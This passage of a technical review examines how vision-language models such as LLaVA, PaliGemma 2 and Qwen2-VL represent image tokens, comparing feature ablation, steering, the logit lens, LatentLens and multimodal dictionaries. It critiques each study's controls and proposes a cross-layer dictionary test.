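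The left-to-right direction barely transferred from text to images in any of the three models tested. This is consistent with the gains in spatial accuracy, because Gan and colleagues' direction represents spatial words in general and does not favour left over right.

Zeng and colleagues also used a more careful judging procedure than VISTA's. Their judge saw the edited and unedited outputs unlabeled and in random order, and had to choose the one that showed more of a named quality. Its agreement with human raters was 0.62 (Cohen's kappa). Kravets and colleagues don't report how well their judge agrees with human raters.

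### Removing features at the text positions

Batra and colleagues found spatial features by comparing dictionaries before and after multimodal training. To test these features, they projected one feature's direction out of the text positions at every layer. They removed it from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream so that later layers could not bring it back. The assistant then answered yes-or-no questions about spatial relations.

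Removing the top features in each assistant lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. General question answering on VQAv2 changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing the same features also had little effect on questions about non-spatial relations, such as whether someone is wearing or holding something. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) found that edits using directions derived from text came with less attention to image tokens, but the stable VQAv2 scores make a general loss of attention to the image unlikely here.

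Batra and colleagues tested each feature on questions built from the examples that activated it most strongly. This is a sensible way to check whether the model uses an active feature, but the losses could be much smaller on spatial questions in general. They also ranked the features by the loss each caused, which favours features whose measured losses happened to be high.

As a control, removing ten randomly selected features from the same layers caused an average loss of only 0.5 points, so the projection itself does little harm. But those ten features were not chosen for large effects or tested on their own top examples. They may also have been mostly inactive on these questions, in which case removing them would change little. A stricter control would use non-spatial features that are equally active on the same questions.

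Batra and colleagues also tested the method on other abilities in PaliGemma 2. Removing single features for reading text in images lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points in the matching categories of a text-reading benchmark. Removing features linked to unsafe requests cut the rate of successful attacks by 18 to 28 points. Some candidate safety features made the model produce broken text instead of refusing, so the researchers had to filter them out.

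#### Before and after instruction tuning

The study also removed the same ten spatial features from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which had multimodal pretraining but no instruction tuning. The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the instruction-tuned version. Removing the features for "behind" and "facing" slightly helped the earlier version but hurt the tuned one.

This is more direct evidence about training than the rotation of features, because the directions and questions are the same and only the model's weights differ. Instruction tuning probably made the model rely more on these directions. The comparison is still biased toward larger losses in the tuned version, because Batra and colleagues found the features in that version and ranked them by the losses they caused in it. If the earlier version was less accurate at the start, its accuracy also had less room to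 fall.

The experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal fine-tuning instead of inheriting them from the base language model. Both versions had already learned from images, and the experiment did not include the original Gemma 2. Asking the original Gemma 2 the same spatial questions about scenes described in words would show whether it already relied on these directions.

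#### Improving answers

Steering with these features raised accuracy less than removing them lowered it. In the pretrained PaliGemma 2, adding a single feature's direction at the text positions raised spatial accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and adding all ten raised it by 3.7. A mean-difference direction at one layer raised it by 9.0 points, and using such directions at several layers raised it by 10.8. Adding the feature's own direction to these increased the gain to 12.6. As in Gan and colleagues' tests, mean differences accounted for most of the gain at text positions.

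#### What remains untested at the image positions

Both the removal and the steering experiments edited only the text positions. In LLaVA-MORE, image tokens come before the words, so the edits cannot affect them. The losses in that model show that it uses these directions while processing the question and answer. But the image tokens may represent the spatial relation quite differently, and the model could have worked out the relation from them at the text positions.

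Projecting the same directions out of the image positions alone would test this. If spatial accuracy fell much more than it does when equally active non-spatial features are removed, the image tokens would have to carry useful spatial information along those directions. If it did not, the model probably puts the relation into that form only at the text positions.

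## Other ways of reading image tokens

Besides using a text-trained dictionary, researchers can check whether an image token resembles language by comparing it with the model's output vocabulary, the model's activations on real phrases, or features learned from images and text together. The results differ most for the early layers. The logit lens finds recognisable words mainly late in the network, whereas LatentLens finds them from the input onwards.

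### The logit lens

A language model normally turns only its final residual stream into scores for the next word, by multiplying it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer $l$ and takes the word with the highest score:

$$w_i^{(l)} = \arg\max_{w}\,\left[h_i^{(l)} W_U\right]_w$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for text in 2020, and Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied it to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. On a photograph of someone in a patterned sweater, the method produced fragments such as "swe", "diam" and "cross", which seem to name the sweater and its pattern.

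To measure how often this happens, they took 170 COCO photographs with one large object and found the layer at which the most object patches gave the object's name. On average, 23.7 per cent of the patches did so, and the best layer was 25.7 out of 33. For Qwen2-VL 2B, the figures were 6.5 per cent and layer 25.1 out of 29. Picking the best layer for each image raises these percentages, but requiring the object's name lowers them, since "diam" on a sweater counts as a failure.

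*Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) describes a similar pattern with captions. The share of caption words that the logit lens recovered from image tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then fell.

The late peak may reflect the method more than the tokens. Training fits $W_U$ to the last layer, so the logit lens tends to work best near the output even on text. It also shows what the model would predict next, which may differ from what a token represents. For a picture containing the printed word "couch", Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", both plausible continuations. An image token could therefore represent a couch at layer 2 without the logit lens detecting it.

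#### Removing the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues also tested where LLaVA-1.5 stores information about an object. They replaced selected image tokens with an average image token and counted how often the assistant stopped mentioning a small object it had previously identified. Replacing the tokens on the object, about 13 of them, made the assistant stop mentioning it in 33 per cent of cases. Also replacing the ring of patches around the object, about 33 tokens in total, raised the figure to 72 per cent. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in only 2 per cent of cases.

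The information therefore sits near the object but spills into neighbouring patches. This may partly explain CLIP's low localisation scores with VISTA.

In another test, Neo and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 10 made no difference, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut accuracy to 82 per cent of its normal level. LLaVA-1.5 evidently takes object information from the image tokens fairly late, but that does not mean the tokens had to become word-like first.

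### LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues argue that an activation inside a language model is most naturally compared with other activations from inside that model. Their method, LatentLens, runs about three million phrases from Visual Genome, a collection of image-region descriptions, through the language model. It stores the activations at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry at each layer, and then compares each image token with every stored text activation by cosine similarity.

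The five most similar activations serve as the token's description, and they may come from any of the eight layers. For example, a patch of a church tower matched the word "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower. Very long vectors are not a problem here because cosine similarity ignores their length.

#### How many tokens are interpretable?

The main experiment paired each of three frozen language models (OLMo 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP), making nine assistants. Krojer and colleagues also tested six public assistants. For each assistant, layer and method, GPT-5 judged 100 image patches. It received the photograph, with the patch and its immediate neighbours outlined, and five candidate words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the outlined region, expressed a related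 idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

The LatentLens paper compares LatentLens with the logit lens and with a method it calls EmbeddingLens, which finds the nearest input word embeddings. In the table below, the middle column covers the nine frozen assistants, and the last column averages over all 15 assistants and all the layers tested.

| Method | Interpretable tokens by layer, frozen assistants | Overall average |
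|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, under 20% with Qwen2 | 32% |
| Logit lens | under 25% in early layers; 60–80% with OLMo at layers 24 and 30 | 24% |
| LatentLens | mostly 60–85% at every layer; about 53% at the last layer for some OLMo versions | 68% |

The choice of method can greatly change the share of image tokens that appear interpretable. With Llama 3 and DINOv2, 7.2 per cent of the image tokens were interpretable with the logit lens and 77.4 per cent with LatentLens. Tuned Lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer to the logit lens, improved the results slightly in one of four assistants and made them worse in the other three.

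LatentLens does have a lenient test. Each token gets five chances, a word can match something elsewhere in the picture, and the phrases all describe images, so most of the candidate words name visible things. Two of the study's other results indicate how much this matters:

- After only 100 training steps, about 12 per cent of the tokens in the OLMo and CLIP assistant were interpretable, so an almost untrained projector scores poorly.
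- The assistant trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" still scored about 38 per cent, thanks to a few generic words such as "background", "upper" and "outside".

Generic words could therefore account for a substantial part of the score, but probably not most of it. Specific visible content was also the most common kind of match, at roughly 65 to 75 per cent of the interpretations.

During training, interpretable tokens became common in the early layers first. After 1,000 steps, 67 per cent of tokens in the first two layers tested were interpretable, compared with 17 per cent in deeper layers. After 6,000 steps, the figure was about 75 per cent across the layers tested. If the language model had to translate image tokens into something text-like, one would expect the deeper layers to improve first.

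Results varied more among the public assistants. LatentLens found 86 per cent of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, between 55 and 62 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B, and only 33 to 35 per cent in two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hubs", a few text activations that are the nearest neighbours of most image tokens whatever the picture shows. They removed the hubs by standardising each dimension, separately for images and text. In the three assistants they corrected, including both larger ones, roughly 50 to 80 per cent of tokens were then interpretable at every layer.

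#### Which text do early image tokens resemble?

Image tokens entering the language model were usually closest to text activations from the middle layers, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, most neighbours of the input tokens came from text layer 8. From layer 8 onwards, image tokens were closest to text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest text came from layer 16 at every depth. All six public assistants also showed a leap, though only to layer 4 in Qwen2-VL 7B.

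The layer numbers are approximate because the comparison included only eight layers. A more serious concern is that text layer 16 of Qwen2 may contain a few hubs, which are activations close to almost everything. That layer would then provide the closest matches at every depth without any special resemblance in meaning. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few unusually large dimensions dominated the similarities, but standardisation later removed hubs in other assistants. Repeating the layer comparison with standardised activations would show whether hubs explain the result.

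LatentLens also does not show that the assistant uses the meanings it finds, as Krojer and colleagues acknowledge. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to share.

### Dictionaries trained on images and text

If an assistant uses the same features for pictures and words, a dictionary trained on both should contain features that fire on a concept in either form. *Line of Sight* tested this in a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Vicuna 7B, whereas SAE-V used a Mistral version. *Line of Sight* trained ReLU dictionaries with about 32,000 features at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using captioned images. Human raters described the text and the image patches that activated a feature, and called the feature multimodal if the two descriptions matched.

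Image and text features were largely separate in early layers, but the share of multimodal features rose with depth. The raters examined at most 25 dictionary features per layer, too few to measure the trend precisely. But the share of multimodal neurons also rose, and neurons do not depend on how a dictionary was trained, so the trend is probably not an artefact of the dictionaries.

Separate image and text features are limited evidence of separate meanings. The dictionaries used only about five active features per token, so training favors features that each explain a lot. If all image tokens share a large offset from text, a dictionary may learn one feature for "dog in a picture" and another for the word "dog", because a shared dog feature would need a second active feature to represent the offset. Subtracting the average image activation from image tokens and the average text activation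 from text tokens before training would reduce this problem.

*Line of Sight* also includes a splicing test, which the main studies of text-trained dictionaries lack. Replacing the image tokens with their reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly on three question-answering benchmarks, while replacing every token lowered it almost to chance. The small drop is encouraging, but accuracy would also stay high if the later layers barely needed the image tokens. Setting those tokens to zero at the same layer and asking the same questions would test this.

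The researchers zeroed the image tokens at different layers and measured whether the description was coherent, but not whether it was correct. Zeroing them after layer 12 had a negligible effect on coherence. They conclude that the model has transferred the image information to the text positions by then, but a fluent description of the wrong picture would also count as coherent. Neo and colleagues' attention results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 still uses the object's tokens after layer 15.

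#### Text directions that failed

The same study tried to make LLaVA-NeXT describe one ImageNet class as another. Directions computed from image activations worked well, especially in early layers. Directions computed from text did no better than random ones, whether they came from the unembedding matrix or from activations on the class names.

This counts against the assumption that text directions work on image tokens in general. It does not contradict the edits in PaliGemma 2 and VISTA, which used dictionary features in other assistants. An activation on an isolated class name may also contain a lot besides the concept, such as the model's guess about the next word. The researchers' explanation is that image tokens become more text-like in late layers, where the assistant hardly uses them.

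#### A dictionary at the projector's output

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* examines image tokens before any language-model layer has changed them. The researchers trained one dictionary on the output of LLaVA-1.5's projector and another at layer 6, then mapped which patches activated each. The main active regions were the same for both, with additional patches active at layer 6. The researchers take this as a sign that visual features persist through the early layers instead of turning into abstract language.

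They describe their evidence, which consists of example pictures, as qualitative and preliminary. The maps show where features are active, but a region can stay active while its meaning changes completely. Matching features between the two dictionaries, or running the projector dictionary on layer 6, would be more informative.

Another limitation of the study's finding that pictures and text activate overlapping features is that both conditions involve words about the same concept, such as a clock. For the picture condition, the researchers took features from the description LLaVA wrote, and for the text condition they used a prompt asking it to define the concept. The overlap therefore provides little evidence about the image tokens.

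### Does late alignment impair factual recall?

A language model that can answer which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in when given its name may fail when given a photograph instead. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to late alignment. In text-only models, early MLP layers retrieve facts about an entity at the token positions of its name. If an assistant recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the early layers that would have retrieved the country have already run.

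One study tested 14 multimodal models on questions about pictures from Wikipedia. Each model first had to name the pictured entity, and the question was discarded if it could not. The study then compared the model's accuracy with that of a baseline that received the name in text instead of the picture. The baseline was the original language model or, for some models, the same multimodal model. Accuracy was lower with pictures for 11 of the 14 models. The table shows selected results, including a second run in which the models reasoned before answering.

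| Assistant | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Gap | Name, reasoning | Picture, reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% | 11 | 35% | 18% | 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% | 16 | 45% | 37% | 8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 41% | 24% | 17 | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41% | 23% | 18 | 46% | 28% | 18 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% | 5 | 45% | 48% | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% | 2 | 35% | 43% | −8 |
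| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 41% | 46% | −5 |

The LLaVA-style assistants clearly do worse with pictures than with text, but the cause is less certain. If late recognition is the problem, reasoning should help, because the assistant can write down the name of what is pictured and then process it as ordinary text. Reasoning halved the gap for LLaVA-1.5 13B and closed it for Pixtral, but the gap did not change for LLaVA-MORE and grew for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the 7B result to badly structured answers.

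Another possible cause is that visual instruction tuning made the language model forget facts or get worse at the required answer format. The comparison includes these effects because its baseline is the language model from before this tuning. Asking the tuned assistant the same questions with the name given in text instead of a picture would separate these effects from late recognition.

#### Patching the missing facts

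Venhoff and colleagues also gave the original language model the name and copied its early MLP outputs into three LLaVA assistants. They tested each assistant on 100 questions that the language model had answered correctly and the assistant had not. Copying the outputs corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when the outputs were copied into random positions.

The difference supports the idea that the assistants lack something the early layers normally provide. However, the researchers chose each position by estimating where the patch would most favour the language model's answer, which was always correct on these questions. Random patching did not use these estimates, so some of its disadvantage comes from the selection method.

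Another method, back-patching, copies activations from later layers into earlier ones and runs the model again. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that it often works on text questions that require two steps, such as finding an inventor and then the inventor's mother. In the LLaVA assistants, back-patching the image tokens corrected only 13 per cent of the answers. One would expect a better result if those tokens had contained a usable representation of the entity by the middle layers.

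#### Question tokens and word embeddings

In the probing experiment, Venhoff and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the pictured object from each layer's activations at the question tokens rather than the image tokens. Accuracy in the LLaVA assistants rose sharply only in the middle-to-late layers. This rise shows when information about the object reaches the question tokens, but the image tokens might have represented the object clearly since the input.

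Their evidence about the image tokens themselves is that the projector's output had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08 with word embeddings in three LLaVA assistants. They conclude that image tokens lie almost at right angles to text. This is a weak test of meaning if the average covers the whole vocabulary, because a word's embedding can also be nearly at right angles to those of most other words. Krojer and colleagues initially saw many meaningful nearest words in an OLMo assistant at similarities of only about 0.07 to 0.15. A better test would check whether the few closest words fit the picture, which an average doesn't show.

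### Semantic density at the input

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about early image tokens. They studied two PaliGemma models and Qwen2-VL 2B, mostly with 100 to 200 examples, and describe image tokens as "semantically dense" from the input onwards. They say text tokens begin as little more than word forms and gain meaning from context in later layers. On their account, the early layers therefore work mainly on the text, and the model retrieves visual information afterwards.

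There is little direct evidence for density. In one example, Shanbhag and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of a blueberry image patch after projection were visually related patches. This shows that the projector preserves some visual structure, but the comparison does not involve text. A vision encoder's output could have the same structure without being language-like. Shanbhag and colleagues rely on LatentLens for the connection with language.

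Their second argument is that image tokens change little between layers. In PaliGemma 3B, copying activations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 barely changed the output distribution when done at the image positions (average KL divergence of 0.20), but changed it drastically when done at the text positions (34.23).

The text and image conditions are not comparable. The text positions include the one that produces the answer, so overwriting them near the end of the network destroys the prediction. The image result could mean that the tokens had not changed, or equally that the last three layers hardly use them. Copying in tokens from a different picture would distinguish these explanations. If that also had no effect, we could not infer from the experiment how stable the representations are.

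They also replaced some image tokens with similar caption tokens and found that these positions received more attention. They interpret this as extra processing of less developed representations. But a word embedding also differs in length and direction from the thousand image tokens around it, so the extra attention may have little to do with semantic density.

### Why the methods disagree

A token can have a meaningful nearest neighbour and still be mostly unlike text. In several of Krojer and colleagues' assistants, the best match at layer 16 typically had a cosine similarity of between 0.15 and 0.4. If $c$ is the cosine between an image token $x$ and a text activation $r$, the best multiple of $r$ leaves this share of the token's squared length unexplained:

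$$\min_a \frac{\|x - a\,r\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} = 1 - c^2$$

A single neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to an image token leaves 84 per cent of the token's squared norm unexplained. A dictionary can combine dozens of directions, so it may do much better. But LatentLens needs only a recognisable component of the vector, whereas a low reconstruction error requires the dictionary to account for nearly all of it. LatentLens can therefore identify a token's meaning correctly even when the dictionary reconstructs the token poorly.

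The choice of layer is another likely source of disagreement. Suppose an image token at layer 2 resembles text at layer 8. The layer 2 dictionary has many word features, but it might reconstruct layer 8 text badly too. Its error on the image token would then come from the layer mismatch, even if the token has a clear, word-like meaning.

This explanation does not fit the dictionary results perfectly. Text layers 8 to 16 of a 32-layer model are a quarter to half of the way through, which corresponds to about layers 7 to 13 in Gemma 2 2B. If image tokens kept resembling text from that depth, the Gemma dictionaries should have fitted them well there, but the measures converged only around layer 18. The explanation also does not account for why the frozen Llama 3.1 assistant's image tokens never fitted, unless a good match was obscured by their length.

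### Testing every dictionary on the same tokens

A more decisive test would run the dictionaries from all layers on the same image tokens. For each pair of layers, a researcher would run the layer $m$ dictionary on the image tokens from layer $l$ and record the FVU, both with the tokens as they are and after rescaling them to the typical length of text at layer $m$. The layer-by-layer studies of frozen assistants cover only the diagonal of the resulting grid, where $l = m$. LatentLens compares across layers, but with stored text activations instead of dictionaries. The main explanations predict different results for early image tokens:

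| Explanation | Expected result for early image tokens |
|---|---|
| They already resemble middle-layer text | Middle-layer dictionaries fit well and their labels match the picture |
| The language model has yet to translate them | No dictionary fits well, and few labels match |
| Their length causes the misfit | The fit is poor before rescaling and good afterwards, even with the dictionary for the same layer |
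| Only a small component resembles text | Middle-layer labels match, but the reconstruction stays poor |

Computing the same grid for text tokens is an essential control. The language model may represent a concept along slightly different directions at layers 4 and 12, so the layer 12 dictionary might fit layer 4 text badly too. A researcher should therefore test whether a later dictionary fits image tokens better than it fits text tokens from the same early layer. The label test also needs the shuffled-picture control.

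For Gemma 2 2B, the full grid has 26 × 26 = 676 combinations. Testing them requires no new training, and a researcher would have to compute the image activations only once. The same is true of Llama 3.1 8B, where the test would be especially informative. If a middle-layer dictionary fitted the image tokens at Llama's early layers, the failure on the diagonal would largely come from comparing the wrong layers. If no dictionary fitted even after rescaling, Llama would be using image tokens that its text features cannot describe.
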